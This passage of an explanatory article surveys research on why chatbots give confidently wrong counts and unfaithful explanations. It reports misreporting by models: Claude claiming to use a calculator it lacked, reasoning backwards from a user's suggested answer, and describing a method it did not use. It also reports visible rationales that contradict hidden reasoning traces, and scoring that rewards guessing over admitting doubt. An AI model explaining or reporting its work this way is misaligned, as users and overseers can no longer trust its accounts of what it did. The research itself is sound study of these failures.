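Agreement is harder to interpret. Suppose again that the list has eleven items. Two attempts agree 38% of the time, but they agree on the correct "11" only 11% of the time, so when they agree, they are wrong more than 70% of the time. The sandwich is a real example, with 510 nearly identical answers that were all wrong. Three different models agreed, so asking a second chatbot wouldn't necessarily have helped.

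In one of Ait Hou and colleagues' counting tests, Qwen 2.5 32B was given a list of eleven items. Once the first digit was in place, the model's probability for 12 was so high that about nine in ten attempts at temperature 1 would give that wrong answer.

Repeats within the same conversation are worth less, because the earlier answer can influence the next one.

Researchers have developed formal methods that ask a model the same question repeatedly. One is self-consistency, also known as majority voting, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google introduced in 2022. The model writes several chains of thought, and the system returns the most common final answer. This helps when the mistakes are spread over many different answers, so that the correct one is still the most common.

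Voting also makes a common mistake more consistent. With the probabilities from the worked example, a single answer is right 49% of the time if the list has twelve items and 33% of the time if it has eleven. A vote among a very large number of answers would almost always return "12", so it would nearly always be right for the list of twelve and wrong for the list of eleven. Averaging estimates has the same weakness. The average of GPT-5.4's answers for the sandwich was still 34 grams too high.

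Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, measures how much the answers vary instead of picking the most common one. It groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "12", "twelve" and "there are 12 items". If p is the share of answers in each group, the entropy is −Σ p log<sub>2</sub> p. If ten attempts give 12 five times, 11 three times and 13 twice, the entropy is about 1.49. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 3.32 if all ten differed.

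This measure ignores how far apart the numbers are. Answers of 12, 11 and 13 in those proportions have the same entropy as answers of 12, 40 and 300, although the second set is a much stronger warning. The range or standard deviation would distinguish the two sets. Low entropy also doesn't prove accuracy, because if a model always gives the same wrong number, its answers have an entropy of 0.

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) looks for a better sign that a repeated answer is right. It removes the last quarter of a finished chain of thought and has the model write that part again. Across five reasoning models and four sets of maths and science problems, correct answers came back more often than wrong ones. For gpt-oss-120b on difficult science problems, correct answers came back 66.0% of the time and wrong answers 22.3%.

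Voting can therefore give extra weight to answers that return after the rewrite. In a simplified case with only one possible wrong answer and unlimited attempts, ordinary voting succeeds if the model is right more than half the time. Weighted voting lowers that threshold to the wrong answer's return rate divided by the sum of the right and wrong answers' return rates, which here is 22.3 ÷ (66.0 + 22.3), or about 25%.

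The advantage is smaller where the model often repeats its wrong answers. On one set of competition maths problems, the same model repeated its correct answers 95.5% of the time and its wrong ones 61.7% of the time. Iwase and colleagues didn't test counting, and their method needs a written chain of thought to cut short, which a chatbot that replies with only "52" doesn't provide.

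## Why does a wrong number sound certain?

A single reply doesn't show how widely the model spread its probability across different numbers. "There are 52 names" reads the same whether the model gave "52" a probability of 95% or 35%. The sentence sounds factual in both cases because the model writes "There are" before it samples the number.

### Three things called confidence

People use "confidence" for three different things here. The first is the probability the model gives to the number's tokens. If it writes "52" as two tokens and gives "5" a probability of 60% and then "2" a probability of 50%, the whole number has a probability of 30%. The second is the confidence the model states when someone asks how sure it is, such as "I'm 90% sure". The third is the tone of the reply, including hedges such as "roughly" and refusals to answer.

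*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar division and warns that the signals are "not interchangeable". A model's token probabilities can predict its accuracy well while its stated confidence predicts it poorly, or the other way round. Chatbot users normally see only the stated confidence and the tone.

A chatbot generates its stated confidence as text, like the rest of its answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model learns how people express confidence, not how often the model is right when it expresses confidence the same way. When a model gives its confidence as a decimal, it assigns a probability to each possible next digit. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reads these probabilities just after the model has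 written "0." If "9" has a probability of 60% and "8" has 40%, the user sees either 0.9 or 0.8, depending on which digit is sampled.

Asking a model for a rating may also change the state being rated. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had eight open-weight models rate states such as how happy or focused they were, and used probes to track the same states inside the network. The rating question shifted the probe readings considerably, and the ratings matched the readings taken after the question much better than the ones taken before it. *Don't Ask* didn't test confidence in answers, but a chatbot's "90% sure" could have the same problem.

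Token probability can also mislead, because it combines uncertainty about the number with uncertainty about the wording. Suppose a model always answers 52, but starts its reply with "There" 60% of the time and with the number 40% of the time. The probability of "52" as the first token is then only 40%. After a written count, the probability can instead be too high, because a model that skipped a name can still assign a probability near 100% to the total it copies from its last line.

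### What calibration measures

Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions, gives its confidence as 90% each time, and gets six right. Its confidence was 30 percentage points too high. A model is well calibrated if about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, about half of those it gives with 50% confidence are right, and so on.

Researchers often summarise this as expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If the same chatbot also gives ten answers at 50% and gets five right, the two gaps are 0.30 and 0, so its calibration error is 0.15.

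Calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence helps a user pick out the wrong answers. A chatbot that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. A second measure, AUROC, gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

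### What the measurements show

The best direct comparison for numbers uses estimates. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked small commercial models questions from school science competitions, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Answers were given as powers of ten, so "13" meant about 10<sup>13</sup> pennies. The models had to give ranges that should contain the right answer 99% of the time. On average, the ranges contained it about 65% of the time.

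For GPT-4o mini, they also built ranges from the token probabilities. They had the model answer with an integer only, then added the likeliest integers until their combined probability passed the target. The range ran from the lowest of these integers to the highest. These are the shares of ranges that contained the right answer:

| Target | Range the model stated | Range from token probabilities |
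|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The token probabilities evidently reflected much more uncertainty than the ranges the model stated. Asking for more certainty barely changed the stated ranges. However, on a score that penalises both misses and needless width, ranges from the token probabilities did better than the stated ranges at only two of the three targets, and worse at the 90% target.

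Token probabilities can also be badly wrong for counts. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) reports that models that read images often assigned a wrong count a probability above 90%. In one example, a model gave "Four" a probability of 92% for an image of three baseball players. The paper suggests that repeated sampling exposes such errors because the model's answers vary between "Four" and "Three". But with "Four" at 92%, a few samples could easily all give the same wrong answer.

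Counting tests by Ait Hou and colleagues found something similar with text. One model gave a wrong second digit a probability of almost 90%, even though a probe could often recover the right count from inside the model. These cases show that a wrong number can have a high probability, but not how often it does.

Repeating the question does seem to help tell right answers from wrong ones for simpler questions about images. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested three small models on whether a given object was in a picture. The probability of the answer barely separated right from wrong, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.55. Agreement among ten sampled answers separated them better, with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81.

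On tasks other than counting, the confidence small models state is often almost no guide to whether their answers are right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for their confidence as a percentage, gave a figure near the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong.

A chatbot's confidence ratings can also contradict each other. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a test in which models rated their confidence in each of four possible answers to a question. Only one answer could be right, so the ratings should have added up to 100%. Presenting the answers as the model's own raised its confidence in them. The average totals then ran from about 198% to 315%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence, compared with 135%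 to 243% when the same kind of answers came from the user.

Stronger models aren't necessarily better calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and a model with 32 billion parameters the same 300 questions and asked them along the way how likely they were to succeed. Gemini succeeded more often (72% against 66%), but its calibration error was about twice as large (0.248 against 0.125).

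Whether token probability or stated confidence is the better guide can depend on the text in front of the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared the two for five open-weight models on four sets of general questions. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text in front of the answer when they measured its token probability. The probabilities averaged 0.15 after the bare question, where they were usually too low, and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer, where they were always too high. The change of context reversed which signal was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The average calibration error was still lower for token probability, at about 0.31 in both contexts, compared with 0.43 for stated confidence.

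### Why guessing pays

Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and his co-authors offer an explanation for why models give a number at all when they could admit doubt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that developers optimise models for tests that reward guessing. ("Hallucination" is the field's word for a plausible falsehood.)

They first explain how training leads to errors. A model trained on text assigns probabilities to answers, and if those probabilities don't separate right answers from wrong ones, some of the answers it samples will be wrong. For questions with one right answer among C plausible ones, they prove that the error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the share of candidates that the best cut-off on the model's probabilities would misjudge. This share is measured on an even mix of right and wrong candidates. If there are six plausible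 counts and this share is 12%, the model must give a wrong count at least 20% of the time. The theorem assumes that the model has to answer, so it doesn't cover replies of "I don't know".

The way tests are scored gives developers little reason to encourage replies like "I don't know." Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" whenever the model has any chance of being right.

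To change this, wrong answers have to cost something. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for an error. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. These are the average scores for three levels of p:

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty 9 (t = 90%) |
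|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 0.22 | −0.56 | −2.12 | −6.80 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3. If "52" has the made-up 22% probability for the list of 47 names, guessing raises the expected score only if wrong answers carry no penalty.

The same rule affects which model looks best. Suppose two models each know 70 answers out of 100. One leaves the other 30 blank and scores 70. The other guesses and gets five of them right, so it ranks higher with a score of 75, despite giving 25 wrong answers. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer would reduce its score to 50. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit for it, though its scoring guide might still rate "I don't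 know" below a fair answer containing falsehoods.

### Where the incentive argument falls short

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how much of a chatbot's behaviour comes from test scores. Kalai and colleagues didn't compare otherwise identical models trained under the two scoring rules.

Other experiments show that training can make a model's confidence more accurate. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains models with a scoring rule that gives the best score for stating the true chance of being right. The Brier score, a well-known rule of this kind, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For a model that is right 60% of the time, stating 90% gives an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. Stating 60% gives 0.24, the lowest possible. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large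 Reasoning Models* reports that another training method, CalibSFT, lowered the calibration error of a confidence measure based on repeated answers. The error fell from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on familiar kinds of question and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar ones. These results support the idea that training affects confidence, but they don't show whether the popular tests caused the overconfidence.

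Penalties also work only if the model's probabilities are reasonable, because a scoring rule can discourage a model from answering when those probabilities show doubt, but can't create the doubt. By its own estimate, the model that gave "Four" a probability of 92% would still gain by answering under a penalty of 9, because 0.92 − 0.08 × 9 = 0.20.

The argument has another gap when it comes to counting. It explains why guessing beats leaving a blank under right-or-wrong scoring, but a chatbot that can number the names would usually score higher still by doing so. Kalai and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reliably counts letters by spelling words out, while the same company's DeepSeek-V3 fails when it answers directly.

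Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are crude. If a list has 47 names, answers of 48 and 480 count as equally wrong. The categories also leave out ways of hedging other than saying "I don't know".

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) contrasts the incentive argument with a rival explanation, a mathematical result that every language model will answer some possible questions falsely. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could avoid false answers by answering only what it can look up or calculate and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Both claims can be right, since such a system would decline most questions.

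### What human raters add

After training a chatbot on text, developers usually train it on human preferences. People compare replies, a second model learns to predict which replies people will prefer, and the chatbot then learns to write replies that the second model scores highly.

Suppose a rater is choosing between "There are 52 names" and "Roughly 50, but I haven't counted them". If they don't count the list themselves, they may well choose the first, because it answers the question and they won't notice that it's wrong. The survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and that the scoring models learn this bias. But the survey summarises other researchers' work, and preferences about replies in general may not apply to short answers about counts. Raters also tend to favour replies that agree with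 them, which matters more once a user challenges the number.

GPT-4 provides some direct evidence. OpenAI's 2023 charts, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. This stage usually includes training on preferences. The early calibration makes sense because a model that assigns a 90% probability to continuations that occur 60% of the time could reduce its training error by lowering that probability. Reinforcement learning has a different goal, so it can undo this calibration.

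The charts show the probabilities that a 2023 model assigned to the letters A to D, not its tone, and they don't isolate the effect of human preferences from the rest of that training. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* also cites a 2023 finding that, in models trained on human feedback, stated confidence could be better calibrated than token probabilities, though it was still too high. So preference training may make token probabilities less reliable without doing the same to stated confidence.

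### When a familiar name switches off "I don't know"

Chatbots do sometimes decline to answer. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studied how this happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, using tools that identify patterns of internal activity linked to particular concepts. The researchers found a group of patterns that is active by default and leads the model to say it doesn't have enough information.

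When a question was about a familiar person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a pattern for known people and things became active and suppressed the model's default of declining to answer, so the model answered. For an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, the default stayed on and the model declined. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" pattern, the model quite consistently answered that Batkin plays chess.

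The same switch can misfire without any interference. If the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, that recognition can still suppress the default, and the model makes up a plausible answer. In this mechanism, recognising the subject allows the model to answer, whether or not it has the answer.

This suggests an explanation for wrong counts, but the published examples of this mechanism involve names. "Strawberry" is a familiar word and a guest list is a familiar kind of text, so either might switch off the default even if the model has no exact count. Counting questions may also barely trigger the default, because the conversation contains everything needed to answer them. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that working out how a model handles a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours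 of human work.

The finding also limits the incentive argument. Anthropic attributes this kind of refusal to training against made-up answers, so developers evidently reward "I don't know" in some situations, regardless of how popular tests score it.

### Leaving room for doubt

Some prompts leave no room for the reply to express doubt. A model told to answer with only a number has to write "52" whether it assigns that answer a probability of 95% or 35%. This makes every wrong answer look equally certain. Many of the counting experiments used this format, which makes tests easy to grade.

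Letting a chatbot decline to answer may not stop it from giving a wrong count. Kalai and colleagues asked chatbots to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" and, if they knew the answer, to reply with the number alone. The answer is one. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did similarly badly, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. This is a weak test, because the models weren't told what to write if they didn't know. The models are also from early 2025.

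Asking for a range gives the model an easier way to express doubt, but the ranges are usually too narrow. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) tested this on hard counting questions about images, some of them deliberately degraded. It asked versions of GPT-4V, Gemini and Claude for ranges with a 95% chance of containing the right number, but the ranges contained it far less often than that. In some cases the estimate was close, but the range was so narrow that it almost never included the true count. Out of 208 requests to each model, GPT-4V declined nine, Gemini two and Claude none. One picture showed bamboo with the trunks out of sight, which made the trees impossible to count.

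Newer models still give ranges that are too narrow on other numerical tasks. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models to forecast quantities such as the size of a silver shortage, with ranges that should contain the correct value 90% of the time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave ranges that did so 79.1% of the time, and GPT-5.4's did so 75.3% of the time. In *CausalDS* (2026), which tests data analysis, GPT-6 Astra's 95% ranges contained the correct value only 46% of the time. Across the twelve models tested in *CausalDS*, about 72% of the ranges that missed had a reasonable centre but were too narrow.

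Ranges are still more useful than a bare number. Qin and Andriushchenko found that all the models tended to give wider ranges when their estimates were further off, so the width contains some information about the likely error. The confidence scores in Diabettech's carbohydrate study, by contrast, barely tracked accuracy. An answer of "45 to 60" for the list of names at least shows that the chatbot doesn't have an exact count, but a narrow range like "51 to 53" isn't evidence that it counted.

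## When a chatbot explains how it got a number, what is the explanation based on?

In the invented exchange, the user asks how the chatbot counted the 47 names, and it replies, "I went through each one." Checking a reply like this requires evidence of what happened inside the network when it produced the number. Researchers have the clearest evidence of this kind for a sum rather than a count.

### Two routes to 95

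*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it gives only the answer, without writing any working. The paper found two sets of patterns operating in parallel inside the network.

One set works out the rough size of the sum. Patterns for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a pattern for a sum near 92. The other set works out only the last digit. The final 6 and the final 9 activate a pattern that acts like an entry in a memorised addition table, which activates a pattern for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

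The researchers then asked the model, in the same chat, how it had got 95. It described the method children learn at school, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. When the researchers traced the sum in this chat, they found the same patterns as before, so the model hadn't switched to the school method. Its explanation is partly right, because the network did combine the 6 with the 9. But the first digit of 95 seems to have come from the rough estimate, with no sign of a carried 1.

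Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the model's method and its explanation to how it learned each one. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, where people describe the written method. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights to improve its predictions, and nothing required the method it learned to match those explanations.

The memorised 6-and-9 pattern also appears in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. To predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* in a citation, the model in effect has to add 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced this pattern with one for a 9 and a 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. So the pattern affects the number the model produces, at least in that example.

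However, the tracing is indirect. The researchers train a stand-in for part of the network, made of patterns that are easier to interpret, and follow the connections between those patterns. The stand-in reproduces the original imperfectly, and it copies the original's attention weights without explaining them. The method gave the researchers a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. The evidence that the model uses the two routes is therefore stronger than the evidence that it doesn't carry a 1, because the tracing could have missed that step.

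### A calculator that wasn't there

The same study looked at the steps Claude wrote out before giving an answer. One problem needed the cosine of 23,423, which is very hard to find without a calculator. Claude wrote that it had used one, but it had no access to a calculator. The tracing showed no sign of a real calculation, which suggests that the model guessed.

Anthropic's summary for general readers reports "no evidence at all" that the model did the calculation. The paper adds the caveat that the model could be doing something the method can't detect, such as favouring certain digits because cosines are more often close to 1 or −1 than to 0.

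In another version, the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and suggested 4. The model had to find the cosine and then multiply it by 5. The tracing showed that it worked backwards from the suggestion, giving 0.8 as the cosine because 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written steps consistently ended at those answers.

The researchers also gave the model a problem it could solve, which needed the square root of 0.64. Tracing showed that the model did compute the square root of 64, and it got 8 whatever answer the user suggested. Its written working for the cosine and the square root both read like ordinary arithmetic, so a reader couldn't tell from the style which one described a real calculation.

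### What the model has to go on

To explain "52", the model can use the conversation and what it has learned about how people describe counting. It may also have some access to its internal values from when it produced the number.

A transformer's design limits the model's access to its earlier computation. Each layer's attention reads the values that earlier tokens had on entering that layer. If a wrong number overtakes the right one in layer 26 of 28, as happened in one of the open models that miscounted apples, only the last two layers can read the change when the model writes later tokens. What the last layer added is available only through the token that came out. The random draw also happens outside the network, so the model receives "52" but no record that the software might have picked "50".

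A model that can access information about its internal values may also still not report it. Ordinary training on text rewards a model for predicting what people write, and people explaining a count don't describe a transformer's internal values. Human raters can't see those values, so when they reward a convincing explanation, they can't check whether it accurately describes what the network did.

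A reasoning model might number all the names in hidden reasoning before it answers. If the product keeps that reasoning in the text for the next turn, the model can use it when the user asks for an explanation. But if the product removes the reasoning and processes the shortened conversation again, the model has to explain its answer without the written tally or the tally's effects on the internal values of later tokens. Products can handle this differently, and a user usually can't tell from the chat what the model received.

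The model that explains a number may not be the one that produced it. In a product that can pass questions between models, as ChatGPT's voice mode does, one model could answer and another could explain. The second model would have the conversation, but not the first model's internal values.

### The same sentence can be working or a story

Claude's explanation that it "carried the 1" was doubtful when Claude wrote it after the answer. If a model writes those words before the answer, it can read them back and use them to work out the answer, just as it can use a numbered list to count names.

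*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested whether a model uses the carries it writes down. Dalton used three versions of Olmo 3, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, saved after successive training stages. The final version was also trained on problems whose answers a program could check. While a model worked through a sum, Dalton stopped it from attending to a selected statement in its own working and checked whether the digit in the relevant column changed.

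Hiding a statement that used a carry, such as "the hundreds place is 2+4+1", disrupted the digit hardly more than hiding a random statement. This may be because the previous statement often contains the same carry, since it describes the tens column producing it. When Dalton hid both statements, the digit changed significantly more often than when he hid a random pair, which suggests that the digit does depend on the written carries.

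The final version seems to rely on the written carries, with some redundancy. The evidence isn't clean, because hiding the two statements also changed other digits and stopped some answers from finishing. For the earliest version, the difference from random pairs was too uncertain to support the same conclusion.

Another test supports the idea that the written working is itself useful. Dalton gave each version the working that the others had written and asked for a final answer. All three were more accurate with the final version's working than with either earlier version's.

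Changing the carry inside the network was much harder. Linear probes could read carries from the internal values, but in 64 tests, replacing those values before a column's calculation never produced the complete answer expected from the changed carry. A more elaborate method produced that answer 12.5% of the time in the final version. In the counting experiments, too, reading a value was easier than using it to control the answer.

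Written reasoning can affect an answer without fully explaining how the model reached it. In the cosine example where the user suggested 4, the model wrote 0.8 and then used it in the next step, so the written step affected the answer. But it gave a false impression of where 0.8 came from. An explanation is faithful only if it describes the computation that produced the answer, and this one left out the user's suggestion.

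*Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's reasoning trace, which products often hide from users, to the explanation the model then gives with its answer in the same reply. The study tested eight open-weight reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on competition maths problems and other tasks.

In one reply, the model wrote in its reasoning trace that it was guessing, but its visible explanation gave a seemingly careful argument for option C. Yang and colleagues found this kind of rationalisation in all eight models. The smallest models sometimes reached one answer in the trace and gave the user another, and two of them did so in more than 30% of the cases examined.

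The researchers examined only replies where a model had already changed its answer because of a different setting or a misleading cue, so the figure doesn't show how often ordinary explanations disagree with the reasoning. A mismatch between two texts doesn't establish an intention to deceive, though the researchers call these mismatches "scheming". The reasoning trace isn't a direct record of the network's computation. Still, a confident explanation can evidently leave out doubts that the model wrote down moments earlier.

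When the researchers asked Qwen3-8B for shorter replies, the share of text devoted to the trace fell from 78% to 33%, and the replies became less likely to mention the cues that had changed the answer. Asking a chatbot to be brief may remove the parts of an explanation that a user would most want to check.

### When would a self-report count as introspection?

An explanation written after the answer could still be informative if the model had access to its earlier state and reported it correctly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for calling a report introspective.

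1. It must be accurate. "I estimated" fails if the network in fact counted the names exactly.
2. It must be grounded, so that a different internal state would have led to a different report. A model trained to describe itself as a transformer can be right without inspecting anything.
3. The information must come from inside the network. If a model writes "I estimated" only because it sees no tally in the chat, it has made a sensible inference from the text, but it hasn't introspected.
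4. The network must represent something about its own state before it puts the report into words. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to write "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. It might write "I am thinking about love" only because "love" was the likeliest last word.

Lindsey tested for grounding by changing a model's internal state. He recorded the model's internal values when it was about to respond to a request such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average values for other words, which left values that represented dust. He then added these to the model's internal values while asking whether the model detected an "injected thought". The prompt didn't mention dust.

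Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the test, detected and named an injected concept about 20% of the time. The test used 50 random words, and this rate is for the layer and strength that worked best. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word. In 100 trials without an injection, the ordinary Claude models never reported one. Injecting concepts also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the result.

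In one failed trial, after Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied that there was an injected thought and then added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". The concept had clearly affected the text, but the model didn't report it correctly. When he didn't explain the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept. Even in the successful replies, he could verify the detection and the name of the concept but not the vivid descriptions around them.

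Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking a chatbot about an earlier answer. He inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply, where it made no sense, and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. Opus 4.1 normally answered that the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's internal values from before the reply, it answered that the word was intentional.

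This is evidence that a model can use the internal state behind an earlier reply when it produces a later one. But detecting whether a word was expected is much simpler than detecting how the network arrived at a number. A model might be able to recognise "52" as its own answer without being able to report accurately whether it had counted the names one by one.

### Noticing something odd

In Lindsey's main experiment, a model could succeed by detecting that something was unusual, without detecting that someone had changed its internal values. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated these possibilities with a third condition. They left the internal values alone and instructed the model in the prompt that it was "obsessed" with a concept.

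The researchers first gave the models the same two options as Lindsey, an injected thought or no injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B detected real injections and rarely reported one in normal trials, but they also labelled many of the manipulated prompts as injections. The researchers then added a third option, that the manipulation was in the text. Llama did little better than chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen strongly favoured the option that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options and failed with three.

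Singh and colleagues argue that success with two options could come from a general sensitivity to anything irregular. They don't conclude that these models can't introspect. Researchers outside Anthropic can't run the same test on Lindsey's Claude models, so it remains unclear whether those models would have done better.

They also re-examined tests in which models seemed to predict labels derived from their own internal values. A simple classifier that saw only the input matched the models' performance. When the researchers used labels unrelated to the text's meaning, the models' accuracy fell close to what they would get by always choosing the most common label. So the original successes didn't require access to the models' internal values.

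*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports an even more negative result. Ferrara altered the internal computation of eight open-weight models, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, while they worked on ordinary test questions, then asked them whether anything had changed. He asked the same question in matched runs with no alteration. Across 11,216 pairs, the models' reports distinguished altered from unaltered runs no better than guessing (AUROC of about 0.5007).

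The models' internal states contained information about the changes, and linear probes could use it to tell altered runs from normal ones 95.8% of the time in one model and 75.0% in another. After Ferrara trained a model to report such changes, it classified all 200 test runs correctly, with changes that weren't in its training data. The failure was therefore somewhere between the internal state and the written report.

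Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same yes-or-no answer in every usable trial, so its answer didn't show whether Ferrara had altered the computation. However, the model's confidence in that answer tended to be lower when the computation had been altered (AUROC 0.647). The confidence attached to a report can apparently be slightly informative even when the wording is not.

Other research suggests that small models can report internal changes without special training, though Ferrara's result might seem to imply otherwise. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of ten tokens and injected a concept at one of them. The models had to name the affected position or answer "none". Qwen3-4B averaged 54% accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B 44% and Gemma 3 12B 66%, compared with 10% for random guessing among the positions.

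The researchers made the task as favourable as they could by choosing the best layer and strength for each model, keeping the 300 concepts that had worked best, and telling the models which ten positions to consider. With no injection, Llama wrongly named a position 37% of the time. These differences probably explain much of the disagreement with Ferrara, and they make it hard to predict what a model would report in a normal chat.

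Zou and colleagues also identified part of the mechanism. One group of attention heads influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it named. When the researchers redirected the later heads' attention to a different position, the model usually named that position instead. So the model's report used internal information from an earlier token, and an honest account of "52" would need the same kind of access.

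They argue that detecting an internally caused change can count as introspection if the report depends on it in the right way, so they reject the objection that this is only anomaly detection. Singh and colleagues use a stricter notion, in which the network must represent its own states as such. This part of the dispute is about the definition of introspection, so better detection scores alone won't settle it.

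All of these experiments test whether a model can detect a change that researchers made on purpose, such as an injected concept. A model could do that and still be unable to tell whether a number it produced in the ordinary way was an exact count or a rough estimate, which none of the experiments tested.

### Models can learn to report more

Reports can also become accurate without direct training. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, might care more about a washing machine's noise than its price. The researchers gave each character random preferences and never described them in words, so a model had to learn them from examples of choices. In separate chats, they asked the model how much weight it gave each attribute.

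Early in training, a model with 32 billion parameters already made good choices, but the weights it said it used had a correlation of 0.25 with the weights its choices implied. Later the correlation reached 0.83, although the model's choices had improved only modestly and the researchers had never trained it to describe them. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also learned to choose well, but their descriptions ended up somewhat worse than random.

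A model can describe its choices accurately without basing the description on the process that produced them, so the researchers compared the parts of the added training that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for describing the choices. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the overlap averaged 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in those with inaccurate ones. The accurate models seem to have used more of the same internal processes for both tasks. This helps explain how a model can do a task well but explain it badly, as Claude did when it added 36 and 59.

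In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models directly to give explanations. They took patterns from inside Llama 3.1 8B and used other tools to find out what kinds of text activated each one. For example, a pattern that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" would be described as "city names". They then trained several models to produce such descriptions from the internal values alone. The table shows how closely the models' descriptions of new patterns matched the reference descriptions, as scored from 0 to 100 by another language model.

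| Source of the description | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to explain | 76.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained to explain | 77.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained, with help aligning the two models' values | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 70.3 |
| Description of the most similar training example | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without this training, best of five attempts | 40.1 |

Training made a large difference. The model also explained itself better than Qwen explained it, and about as well as a much larger Llama that had extra help. Li and colleagues see this as evidence that a model has an advantage in explaining its own internal values. But the older Llama 3 8B explained the model just as well, so the advantage seems to extend to closely related models with similar internal values.

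A trained model like this still can't simply answer "How did you count?" In this test, researchers chose a pattern and gave it to the model to explain. In a chat, the model would have to find the relevant parts of its own earlier computation and describe how they worked together. Because the reference descriptions come from interpretability tools, the model can also learn the tools' mistakes.

### People make up explanations too

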